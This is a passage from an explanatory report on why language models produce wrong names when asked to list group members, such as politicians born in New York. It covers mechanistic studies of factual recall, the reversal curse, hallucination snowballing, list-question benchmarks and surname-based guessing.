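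The evidence for the third step is that in 68.2% of GPT-2's sentences, the eventual answer was already the top token in the output of at least one attention layer. In the subject's vector, the same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. Attention therefore does more than pass on the tokens most strongly linked to the subject.

False links can enter at the first step. Geva and colleagues counted a word as an attribute if it was an uncommon word in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, which measures co-occurrence. GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". If Bloomberg's name goes through the same process, his vector probably contains both New York and Boston, and the right birthplace depends on the third step selecting the attribute that fits the relation. The study used only correct completions,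 so it doesn't show what happens when that selection goes wrong.

Work on newer models has complicated the three steps without overturning them. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied enrichment in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, open models with about 8 billion parameters each, in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. For prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they searched for a minimal set of layers that had to process Merkel's name, while giving the other layers data from the same prompt about Bill Gates. Most facts needed several layers, which were often not adjacent, and most had at least one backup path through deeper layers. A developer who wanted to correct Bloomberg's birthplace would therefore be unlikely to find it stored in one layer.

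Model families also differ in where they store facts. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLPs are central to storing facts in GPT-type models, while Qwen-based models store them more in attention.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports a network of 489 components that approximates how a much larger model, Llama-70B, behaves on factual questions. The network scores 0.81 for preserving that behaviour, compared with 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter version of the model. The paper presents its results as a sign that models store facts in localised components, which is hard to reconcile with the scattered paths in Hochman and colleagues' work. It doesn't establish that the 489 components carry out the three steps.

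### Adding up support for each candidate

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) examined how the enriched information becomes an answer. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Because the residual stream is a sum and the conversion to logits is close to linear, they could calculate how much each component adds directly to the logit of each candidate answer. For attention heads, they could also split this amount by the tokens it came from.

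They found four sources of support for the correct answer:

| Component | What it supports | Share of the correct answer's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | attributes of the subject, such as Italy and Rome for the Colosseum | 18% |
| Relation heads | many answers of the kind the relation calls for, such as Italy and Spain for "country" | 24% |
| Mixed heads | both | 27% |
| MLPs | many answers of the kind the relation calls for | 30% |

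The boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. A head counts as a subject head if it draws more than ten times as much support for the answer from the subject's tokens as from the relation's, and as a relation head if the ratio is reversed. The shares also leave out several components that reduced support for the answer.

Most components could not produce the right answer alone. Italy ranks first because both "Colosseum" and "country" support it, while Rome gets most of its support from "Colosseum" and Spain from "country". After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the model ranked France first, with Belgium and Paris close behind, which fits this account.

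Some subject heads promote the same words whatever relation the prompt asks about. One still promoted "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". This does little harm, because "basketball" isn't a country and gets almost no support from the relation. New York is more likely to cause an error when the prompt asks for Bloomberg's birthplace, because it is strongly linked to him and, as a place, also gets support from "born in". A result for Alan Turing looks similar. After "Alan Turing is a professor at the university of", the model ranked Manchester first and Cambridge, where he had studied, second.

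A list question gives the group, and the model has to produce the names. Chughtai and colleagues did not test that direction, so the following numbers are invented to illustrate how addition would work in this case. They are the amounts that each part of "politicians born in New York" adds to the logits of two names.

| Part of the request | A former mayor born elsewhere | A legislator born in New York |
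|---|---|---|
| "politician" | 3 | 1 |
| "New York" | 4 | 2 |
| "born" | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 5 |

A lead of 2 in logits makes the former mayor's name e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the legislator's. Without the word "born", the lead would be 4 and the ratio about 55. A contribution of 0 doesn't rule a name out, because it leaves the other contributions unchanged. To put the legislator ahead, "born" would have to add more than 4 to the legislator's name or subtract more than 2 from the mayor's.

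When a model adds up a name's scores on three conditions, strong scores on two can make up for failing the third. A database search returns only people who meet every condition, so a search for politicians born in New York would exclude someone born in Boston, however famous they are in New York.

Sun and colleagues' formula also adds up the links between parts of a prompt and an output. They inferred those links from outputs, whereas Chughtai and colleagues measured contributions inside the model, which is evidence that the model itself combines them by addition. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) still includes additive combination in its summary of how recall works.

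This additive account may describe larger models less well. In Pythia-6.9B, some relation heads already favoured the correct answer. In the case Chughtai and colleagues traced, this happened because information about the subject had reached the relation's tokens earlier. They expect bigger models to use more sophisticated circuits. Such a model might combine "born" and "New York" before either supports any name, so a sum with a separate row for each word would be wrong.

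### The right kind of answer from the wrong cue

The additive account predicts errors in which the relation determines the kind of answer, but something else in the prompt determines which answer of that kind the model gives. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, produced such errors by placing an irrelevant sentence before a question. In one example, the model completed "The original language of A Secret was" with "French" when it saw only that prompt. After a sentence stating that Honda produces the Honda Civic, it answered "Japanese", which is a language, as the question requires, but one associated with Honda.

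The researchers put 3,900 different irrelevant sentences before each of 27,600 unfinished sentences covering 39 relations, which gave about 106 million prompts. The main tests used Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, all open models without the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

The irrelevant sentence changed 38.3% of Llama-3 8B's answers but lowered its accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%. Most of the changes therefore either replaced one wrong answer with another or offset each other's effect on accuracy. In about a quarter of the prompts, adding the sentence moved an answer from outside the model's top ten to first place.

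Cheng and colleagues then read 500 of these newly promoted candidates, including some ranked second or third. They judged that 71% both belonged to the right class and reflected an identifiable feature of the irrelevant sentence, such as Honda's link to Japan. This pattern does not explain the other 29%.

The same competition was visible inside the models. When Cheng and colleagues converted the vector at the last position into vocabulary scores, the top token in one Llama-3 example was "languages" in the middle layers, then "English", and only at the end "Japanese". Across many prompts, the answer supported by the question and the one supported by the irrelevant sentence both gained strength, and layers 17 to 24 largely determined which ended up stronger.

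To test whether this was a cause, they picked 1,000 cases in which the model had given the answer suggested by the irrelevant sentence, and blocked the flow of information from that sentence at layers 17 and 24. In 465 cases, the model went back to an answer that the question alone supported. The probability of the answer suggested by the irrelevant sentence fell by an average of 12.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points when they blocked two random layers. More than half of the answers stayed the same, possibly because information could still flow through the other 30 of the model's 32 layers. The new answers were not necessarily true, since a question alone can also lead to a false answer.

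Model size made little difference. The top prediction came from the irrelevant sentence in about 24% of prompts for Llama-3 70B, compared with 25% for the 8B version. This comparison covers only the outputs, because the tests on internal layers used the smaller models.

In the Bloomberg case, "New York" is essential to the request, unlike the irrelevant cues Cheng and colleagues added. In both cases, the answer is of the right class (a language, a politician) and fits one cue well, but it fails the condition in the question. A chatbot trained to follow instructions may also be better than these models at ignoring a stray sentence about cars.

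In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used five open models with up to 8 billion parameters to study why the correct answer loses support in such cases. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, even though the added sentence doesn't suggest another capital. In their tests on such prompts, the attributes in the subject's vector remained practically unchanged.

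A few attention heads caused much of the drop in accuracy. When the irrelevant sentence was present, these heads drew partly on it and contributed less to the right answer. Blocking about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from drawing on the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks. A model can therefore fail to use information it still has. This fits the Bloomberg case, in which the model answered correctly when asked directly where he was born.

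### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A model that only followed the strongest link would do badly on questions that combine several relations. For example, completing "The capital of the state containing Dallas" requires finding the state first and then its capital. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly completes this prompt with "Austin".

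The researchers built a second model that imitates the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. A feature is a unit that is active only on some texts, and it often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then traced which features influenced which others on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for "capital", activated features that promote the output "Austin".

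Since the imitation is imperfect, they checked the result by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself:

- When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it gave completions that were not capitals.
- When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

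The California test is the most convincing. Nothing in the prompt points to Sacramento, so the answer in this example must have depended on an intermediate state and on the relation "capital of".

Two-step recall is compatible with the additive account. Texas may support Austin, Houston and Dallas, while "capital" supports Austin and Sacramento, and Austin wins because only it has support from both. The two suppression tests produced the kinds of error that this predicts. Chughtai and colleagues had also suggested that addition might explain how a model answers a two-step question in a single pass through its layers. But addition gives the right answer only when the correct name has the highest total, which it didn't in the invented table above.

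It is unclear how often models recall facts in such an orderly way. Even in the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are cases where it succeeded.

Later work also suggests that shortcuts are common. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites a finding that performance fell by nearly a factor of three when direct shortcuts were removed. Research summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a model may retrieve the intermediate item, as Claude did with Texas, without its higher layers using it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats it as an open question whether models split such a query into single steps or learn the combined relation as one unit.

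### Is association different from knowledge?

The model's knowledge that Bloomberg was born in Boston and its association of him with New York both come from the statistics of its training text, and both reach the output through the same layers. True answers also depend on frequency, as Kandpal and colleagues showed with their counts.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured how well models recall scholarly references. Correct recall rose along an S-shaped curve as model size and the topic's frequency in training text increased. These factors accounted for about 60% of the variation in results from 16 models in four families, and the pattern also held in a wider set of 38 models that included closed ones.

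One way to test whether the relation in a prompt constrains the answer is to keep the subject and change the relation. A model passes if it completes "Bloomberg was mayor of" with "New York" and "Bloomberg was born in" with "Boston". If it gives "New York" both times, his name has determined the answer, with too little influence from the relation.

The test has to apply to the whole answer, because a single component can fail it without making the answer wrong. The head that promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan did so regardless of the relation, but other components outweighed it. A constraint can also be too weak to correct the answer. In the invented table, "born" cut the former mayor's advantage from 55 to 7.4 but still left the wrong name ahead.

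When the relation has too little influence, the model probably still contains information about it. Popovič and Färber trained probes, small classifiers that predict something from a model's internal activity, to identify the relation in a sentence just before the model produced the second name. Using the contributions of individual attention heads, the probes picked the correct relation out of five about 90% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They tested four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

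Accuracy alone can't settle the matter either, since an unconstrained answer is sometimes true. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the irrelevant sentence led the model to answer "Portuguese", which happened to be correct. Donald Trump's place on ChatGPT's New York list may be similar. He was born in the city, but his name is so closely linked to New York that the model could have listed him without any influence from the word "born", as it may have listed Bloomberg.

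## Why is listing a group's members harder than placing one person in a group?

A language model may do much better on "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?" than on "Name some politicians who were born in New York," although a database can answer both from the same table. The first question requires going from a person to an attribute, and the second requires going from an attribute to the people who have it. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that only about 17% of the names a model gave on list questions like the second were correct, although it answered about 70% of questions about single names correctly.

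### What a sentence teaches in each direction

Biographies usually give the name before the birthplace, as in "Michael Bloomberg was born in Boston". Pretraining on this sentence trains the model to predict "Boston" from the name, but not the name from "Boston", because the model predicts each word only from the words before it. A sentence that puts the city first, such as "Politicians born in Boston include Michael Bloomberg", would train it to produce the name from the city.

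Probability theory connects the two directions through Bayes' rule:

P(name | born in Boston) = P(born in Boston | name) × P(name) / P(born in Boston)

A model that had learned every politician's birthplace would contain enough information to work out who was born in Boston. But it would have to compute the first term on the right for every politician and compare the results. Next-token training doesn't teach it to do that. A prompt about Boston starts a single computation from the word "Boston", which leads to a name only if training text has linked the two in that order. Sun and colleagues also attribute the problem to learned associations that work in only one direction.

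### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested this with facts that could not have been in any model's training data. They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. In one set of 30 facts the name always came first, and in another set of 30 the description did. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third set gave its facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed.

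The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave these shares of correct answers:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, the model trained on "name, then description" gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Using other model sizes, a different model family or a much larger set of facts did not help.

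The failure occurs when a model recalls a fact from its weights. GPT-4 can easily infer "B is A" when the prompt includes "A is B".

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named the right parent 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent's name from each of the resulting 1,573 pairs and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. Cruise is the famous one of the pair, so a model does not automatically produce a well-known name when the question is reversed.

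This second test is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI can count how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training text. GPT-4 may also have declined some questions to protect the privacy of private individuals. However, Berglund and colleagues found the same gap in the first Llama models, which were not trained to decline such questions.

### Searching for a person by attributes

Fine-tuning adds a few facts to a model that learned most of its facts in pretraining, so it might not represent pretraining well. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave six attributes, including birth date, birth city, university and employer.

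They then trained the models to answer what they call inverse-search questions, such as who was born on a given date in Princeton, for half of the people, and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was close to zero, even when the question gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name, and when the training text contained five differently worded biographies of each person. Using larger models and 50 times as many people made no difference.

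After training on varied biographies with the sentences in random order, the models had learned the facts well enough to answer more than 96% of questions about a person's attributes correctly. Accuracy on inverse search, which means identifying a person from their attributes, improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies so that some attributes came before the name.

They conclude that language models cannot serve as databases. That is too strong for real politicians, because real text includes lists of a city's natives and sentences that mention a group before its members. But the finding suggests that a model's ability to list someone depends on such text. If a legislator's birthplace appears only in biographies that give his name first, a model could correctly place him in New York when a user asks about him by name, but omit him from every list of people born there.

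Word order may also favour the wrong names. American newspapers often put the place before the name when they give a politician's office, as in "New York Mayor Michael Bloomberg", while a birthplace usually follows the name. The training text would therefore contain many passages about Bloomberg's office from which a model can learn to produce "Bloomberg" after "New York". No study cited here has tested this explanation on politicians, but it follows from the experiments on word order.

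When a model reverses a fact, it must also use the right relation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines a valid reversal as going from a fact A R B to B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse of R. From "Bloomberg was mayor of New York", a model may correctly infer that New York had a mayor called Bloomberg. If it lists him among people born there, it has reversed the names but changed the relation.

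### Remedies for the reversal curse

More text alone is unlikely to solve the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law, under which a few items occur very often and most occur rarely. Rare facts may therefore appear in only one order. To address this, they trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words of a name in their normal order. These models did far better on reversal tasks.

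The prediction task used in training also matters. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* studies models that learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. An earlier paper, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), compared Llama with GLM, which was trained on a different prediction task. GLM scored about 80% on a test where Llama scored 0%.

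Work from 2026 has reduced the problem further but not removed it. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the fine-tuning data of an ordinary next-token model with 1 billion parameters and raised its success rate on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%. They also proved that their method can work even in a single-layer transformer, which counts against the view that next-token models cannot do reversal. According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), the remedies it covers all aim to train models on both directions.

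*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that models could reverse a fact only if training had made them predict the entity that the question later asked for. Even then, there was little evidence that the models held one fact usable in both directions, and their internal activity was more consistent with two separate entries. If this also holds for chatbots, a developer who corrects the answer to "Where was Bloomberg born?" may leave the list unchanged.

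A model that writes out its reasoning can sometimes avoid the reverse step. Allen-Zhu and Li report that when GPT-4 was given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence correctly 65.9% of the time, but the preceding one only 0.8% of the time. It could give the preceding verse of the Bible, because it first wrote down the verse's number, subtracted one and recalled the verse with that number.

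A similar method for politicians would be to list people linked to New York, recall each person's birthplace and delete those born elsewhere. The model would then always recall the city from the name, which is the order in which most text presents them. This could remove Bloomberg from the list, but it could not add a legislator who was missing from the initial list.

### How a model produces one name after another

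A list also requires the model to choose several answers and avoid repeating itself. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) studied how two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, do this. The models were asked for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. For example, Llama answered "List three cities from China" with Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou.

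To find out what the layers contribute, Yan and Jia converted the output of attention and of the MLPs into logits for each of the three answers. They did this just before the model produced the first, second and third item. The process looked similar each time:

1. In the middle layers, attention copies information about the subject, such as China, to the last position of the text.
2. From the middle layers onwards, the MLPs raise the logits of all three answers, including any the model has already given.
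3. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowers the logits of the answers already in the list, and the MLPs strengthen this effect.

Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou therefore all have support from the start, before the model has given its first answer. Suppressing Beijing then leaves another city with the most support.

Yan and Jia also blocked attention to the earlier answers and measured how the MLPs' output changed. The earlier answers helped suppress their own logits and also raised the logits of new answers. "Shanghai" thus gets some support from "Beijing", though less than from "China".

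The study used only lists in which all three answers were correct, so it provides no direct evidence about how wrong names enter a list. Yan and Jia leave that question to future work. The two models got all three answers right for about 70% of the countries but only 10% to 15% of the artists and actors, partly because the grading required exact titles. The questions also gave a subject and asked for things commonly listed after it, which may be easier than giving a birthplace and asking for people born there.

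If the same process operates in lists of officeholders, wrong names could enter when the strongest members have already appeared. In this invented example, the model always takes the remaining name with the highest logit:

| Position | Name | Logit | Member of the group? | Precision of the list so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9 | yes | 100% |
| 2 | B | 8 | yes | 100% |
| 3 | C | 6 | no | 67% |
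| 4 | D | 5 | yes | 75% |
| 5 | E | 4 | no | 60% |

C is a well-known associate of the group but not a member, and D is a little-known member. Once the model has named A and B, suppression rules them out, so C comes next even though its logit has not changed. The model could have stopped after two correct names, and each further name adds to the risk of error.

Running out of strong candidates does not explain the ChatGPT answer about New York. The first name on that list, Hillary Clinton, was already wrong, although the model had not yet listed any of the city's many native politicians, so her name must have ranked high from the start. Running out is a more plausible cause of errors in long lists and in lists of small groups.

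### Asking for ten members of a group of four

A request to name ten members of a group presupposes that the group has at least ten. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that models give false answers to questions with false presuppositions, such as "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" A number in a list request can mislead a model in the same way, and users may ask for a specific number without knowing how large the group is.

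Suppose a parliament has four members who trained as dentists, and a user asks for ten. If the reply gives ten different names, at most four can be correct, so its precision cannot exceed 40%. In general, a reply with k different names from a group of M members has a precision of at most M/k when k is larger than M. The invented replies below also have F1 scores, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × P × R / (P + R), and is high only when both are high.

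| Reply | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten names, including all four members | 40% | 100% | 57% |
| Ten names, including three members | 30% | 75% | 43% |
| The four members and no one else | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three members, then a statement that it knows no others | 100% | 75% | 86% |

The first reply shows that a model that accepts the user's false number can give a wrong name even if it knows the group perfectly. If it suppresses names it has already given, as in Yan and Jia's lists, its fifth name has to be wrong. To avoid this, it would have to stop early or correct the user, but the request and the list's numbering both make a fifth entry look like the natural continuation. In the ChatGPT example, the user asked for "some" politicians, so a false number played no part.

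### How an early error leads to others

Each name becomes part of the text that the model continues, so an early mistake can affect what follows. Zhang, Press and their co-authors call this snowballing, and one of their tests is about politicians.

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" used 500 questions asking whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The correct answer was always no. GPT-4 answered 435 wrongly, and the older ChatGPT model 153. Across this test and two others, both models began more than 95% of their answers with "Yes" or "No". After answering "Yes", a model had to name a senator who fit the description, though none existed.

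For example, when asked about officeholders who represented New Hampshire and attended the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 named John P. Hale. Like Bloomberg, Hale meets only one of the two conditions, since he represented New Hampshire but attended Bowdoin College. In a new conversation, GPT-4 gave Bowdoin as his college.

When asked about each senator separately, GPT-4 rejected its own claim in 323 of the 435 cases, so most of the errors did not come from missing knowledge about the senator. In other cases it gave the same false answer again. For example, it answered both times that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College, which he never did.

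GPT-4's error rate stayed between 84% and 88% when Zhang and colleagues changed how freely the model could choose less probable tokens. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question removed every error on the senator questions for both models. This result may exaggerate the benefit, because the test asked only about senators who did not exist, so a model that always answered "no" would also have scored 100%.

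These were yes-or-no questions, and the models date from 2023. Zhang and colleagues suspect that snowballing also occurs in longer, open-ended text, but they did not test lists. Yan and Jia found that earlier answers support new ones, which may explain how snowballing could occur in a list. Once Bloomberg is on a list of politicians born in New York, his name might make other mayors of the city more probable, whether or not they were born there. A researcher could test this by replacing the first name on a list and checking whether the later names change.

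### How researchers build and grade list questions

To measure how well systems handle sets, researchers need questions with a complete list of correct answers. In *QUEST*, Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues (2023) built 3,357 such questions from Wikipedia's category names. They combined categories by intersection, union and difference, and crowdworkers rewrote the results in natural language. A made-up example is "politicians born in Boston who were not mayors of New York", which subtracts one category from another. The systems they tested often did poorly, especially on questions that combined conditions or excluded something.

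QUEST tests document search instead of memory. *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (2026) describes its test set as 1,727 queries over 325,427 Wikipedia documents. The paper grades the first 5, 20 or 100 results on the share of correct documents they contain and on whether the correct ones rank near the top.

*QAMPARI* (2022) contains questions, such as which films a certain producer made, whose answers are spread across several paragraphs. Every question has at least 5 correct answers, and the average is 13. It has about 2,000 questions for development and testing, and more than 60,000 for training.

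For *FanOutQA* (Zhu, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 379 students wrote questions that require at least five Wikipedia articles to answer, and divided each into smaller questions. Their instructions include a worked example that asks for the women in the current president's cabinet and their birthplaces. Its three steps are to identify the president as Joe Biden, list the women in his cabinet, and give each one's birthplace. The second step goes from a group to people, and the third from people to an attribute.

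The model answer lists seven women, among them Kamala Harris, Janet Yellen and Deb Haaland. It leaves out other women whose posts had cabinet rank under Biden, such as Katherine Tai, the US trade representative. A chatbot that includes Tai could be right or wrong, depending on how the grader defines the cabinet.

Zhu and colleagues grade replies in several ways. Loose accuracy is the share of correct answers that appear anywhere in the reply, and strict accuracy is the share of questions for which all the correct answers appear. Neither penalises wrong names, so the reply above with four dentists and six other people would score 100% on both. The researchers also use GPT-4 as a judge to compare the facts in the reply with those in the reference answer.

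In early 2024, seven models answering from memory scored between 34% and 47% on loose accuracy. GPT-4 scored 36%, partly because it declined to answer 44% of the questions.

### Recent scores for answers from memory

*MoNaCo* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) is a newer test of 1,315 questions that people wrote and answered with the help of Wikipedia. One question is whether left-wing parties in Europe are more likely than right-wing ones to have women as leaders. Answering it requires lists of parties and their leaders from 719 pages. The models tested had no access to these pages, and another model, GPT-4.1, graded their answers.

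| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68.1% | 59.5% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 | 66.4% | 59.0% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 62.3% | 53.5% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.5% | 51.5% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.5% | 47.6% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o | 57.4% | 47.0% | 49.0% |

The *MoNaCo Leaderboard* has no scores for the models released in 2026; its newest model is GPT-5, from August 2025. The scores also measure more than listing, because many questions require counting or comparing, and a model can fail at that after recalling the right names. When GPT-4o received all the relevant pages, its score rose by only about 10 points.

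The first five models in the table reason before they answer, and all of them scored higher than the last two, which do not. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are the most useful pair to compare because DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and added training in reasoning. R1 scored about 4 points higher. V3 gained slightly more (5.6 points) when the prompt included 21 worked examples with every intermediate question and answer written out. An instruction to think step by step did not improve the score by itself. Writing out the intermediate lists therefore helps, but even the best model missed about 40% of the correct answers.

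Wolfson and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on the 8,549 list questions that occur as intermediate steps, half of which have five or fewer answers. Its precision was 75% to 80%, but its recall fell sharply as the number of correct answers grew. It therefore left out many members of large groups, but its answers did not contain a correspondingly large share of wrong names.

This precision is far higher than the 17% that Dhuliawala and colleagues measured. GPT-4o is a newer model, but the type of question may matter too. About two thirds of the evidence for MoNaCo's intermediate answers comes from tables, which often give the group in the title and the members below it. A model trained on such text learns to go from a group to its members. Tables of politicians by birthplace are probably rarer.

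## Do models guess from surnames and other surface cues?

The wrong names discussed so far mostly come from texts about the person named. Bloomberg is probably on the New York list because so many documents mention him together with the city. But a model can also give a wrong answer about someone its training text hardly mentions, by guessing from the name alone. If most people in the training text whose surnames end in "-ian" are Armenian, a model may describe an obscure legislator with such a surname as Armenian without having learned anything else about her.

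In a hypothetical parliament, 20 members are of Armenian descent, and 16 of them have surnames ending in "-ian". Four members who are not of Armenian descent have such a surname by marriage. A list based only on surnames would contain 20 names, 16 of them correct. It would include four wrong names and leave out four correct ones, so its precision and recall would both be 80%.

These errors are hard to classify as associated or unassociated hallucinations. The answer changes if the surname changes, so it depends on the subject's name. But it doesn't depend on anything the model has learned about the person, so it is unassociated under the definition used here. A researcher who tests only whether the answer depends on the name would count it as associated.

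### French actors with Italian names

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) found this kind of guessing in BERT, an early Google model that fills in a missing word. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it could have guessed this from Jean, a typical French name. It was wrong about four other French-speaking actors, giving Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane.

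To measure how much such names raised BERT's scores, they removed questions from LAMA, the set of facts that Kang and Choi later used. One filter deleted questions whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. Another dealt with personal names. For the actor Jean Marais, they asked BERT in which language "Jean" is a common name, then did the same for "Marais". If the correct answer was among BERT's top three for either name, they deleted the question about him. This second filter removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

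The table shows how often the top answer was correct. The last column is for a version of BERT that received a vector computed from Wikipedia instead of the spelled name, so it could not use the spelling.

| Questions | BERT | BERT without spelled names |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| Without answers contained in the name | 22.3% | 29.2% |
| Also without revealing personal names | 20.2% | 28.2% |

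Removing questions that are easy for a model will lower its score almost automatically. The last column is therefore the important control, because it shows that the remaining questions weren't much harder for a model without access to the names. Most of the drop in BERT's score came from removing cases like the Apple Watch, and the filter for personal names lowered it by only another 2.1 points. However, these figures are averages over many relations, and the name filter applied to only seven sets of questions, all about people.

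In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) found similar behaviour in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They filled sentences with randomly generated names, so that the models could not have memorised any facts about the people. The models still gave many answers consistently across at least five wordings. Some of these answers followed from the name, such as South Korean citizenship for Kye Ji-Su, and others from the wording, such as London after "was born in".

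Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 sentences that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, from a collection that Geva and colleagues had used to study factual recall. In 510 of them, the model had probably relied on surface cues. The three-step account of recall assumes that a correct answer comes from stored knowledge of the subject, which was probably not the case for these 510. When Saynova and colleagues tested memorised facts separately, MLPs in the middle layers at the subject's last token clearly influenced the answer. For answers based on cues, no single position was decisive, and the late MLPs at the last position seemed to produce the answer.

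A small classifier used these internal effects to predict whether an answer came from recall, a cue, a guess or ordinary text completion. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. But the cue-based examples all involved invented people, while the recalled facts were about real and well-known subjects, so the classifier may have detected that difference rather than how the model arrived at its answer.

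### Twenty thousand invented people

All these models are now outdated. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether newer methods for catching hallucinations still work when a surname predicts the answer. Nobody controls how reliable each surname is as a cue in real text, so they generated 20,000 people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes like those Allen-Zhu and Li used, such as birth city and employer.

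A parameter ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the surname predicts an attribute. Each surname has an assigned value, such as a particular birth city. With probability ρ, a person gets that value. Otherwise, the program picks a value at random. If there are K possible values, the share of people who have the one assigned to their surname is

ρ + (1 − ρ) / K

because a random pick sometimes produces the assigned value too. With 100 cities (an invented number), this share is 1% when ρ is 0 and 90.1% when ρ is 0.9. The training text states each person's attributes correctly, whatever the value of ρ.

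Half of the people appeared in the pretraining text, each in 50 differently worded profiles. Wang and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2 from scratch on this text. They also continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, on a mixture of the profiles and ordinary web text.

To test detection, the researchers asked the small models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training text and of new people they had created by changing only the middle names. For SmolLM2, the new people had entirely random names. A detector had to rank the answers about the new people as more suspect. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random false answer as more suspect than a random true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

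Three of the five detectors used token probabilities, treating a model as unsure when it spread its probability over many tokens. Another used patterns in the model's attention, and the last was a probe trained on its internal activity. At ρ = 0, some detectors separated the two groups well. As ρ rose, AUROC fell for both SmolLM2 and the models trained from scratch, and at ρ = 0.9 most detectors were no longer reliable. Over the same range, answers about people who were not in the training text increasingly matched the values assigned to their surnames. This is good evidence that the models had learned the surname rule and applied it to new people.

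### What happened to refusals

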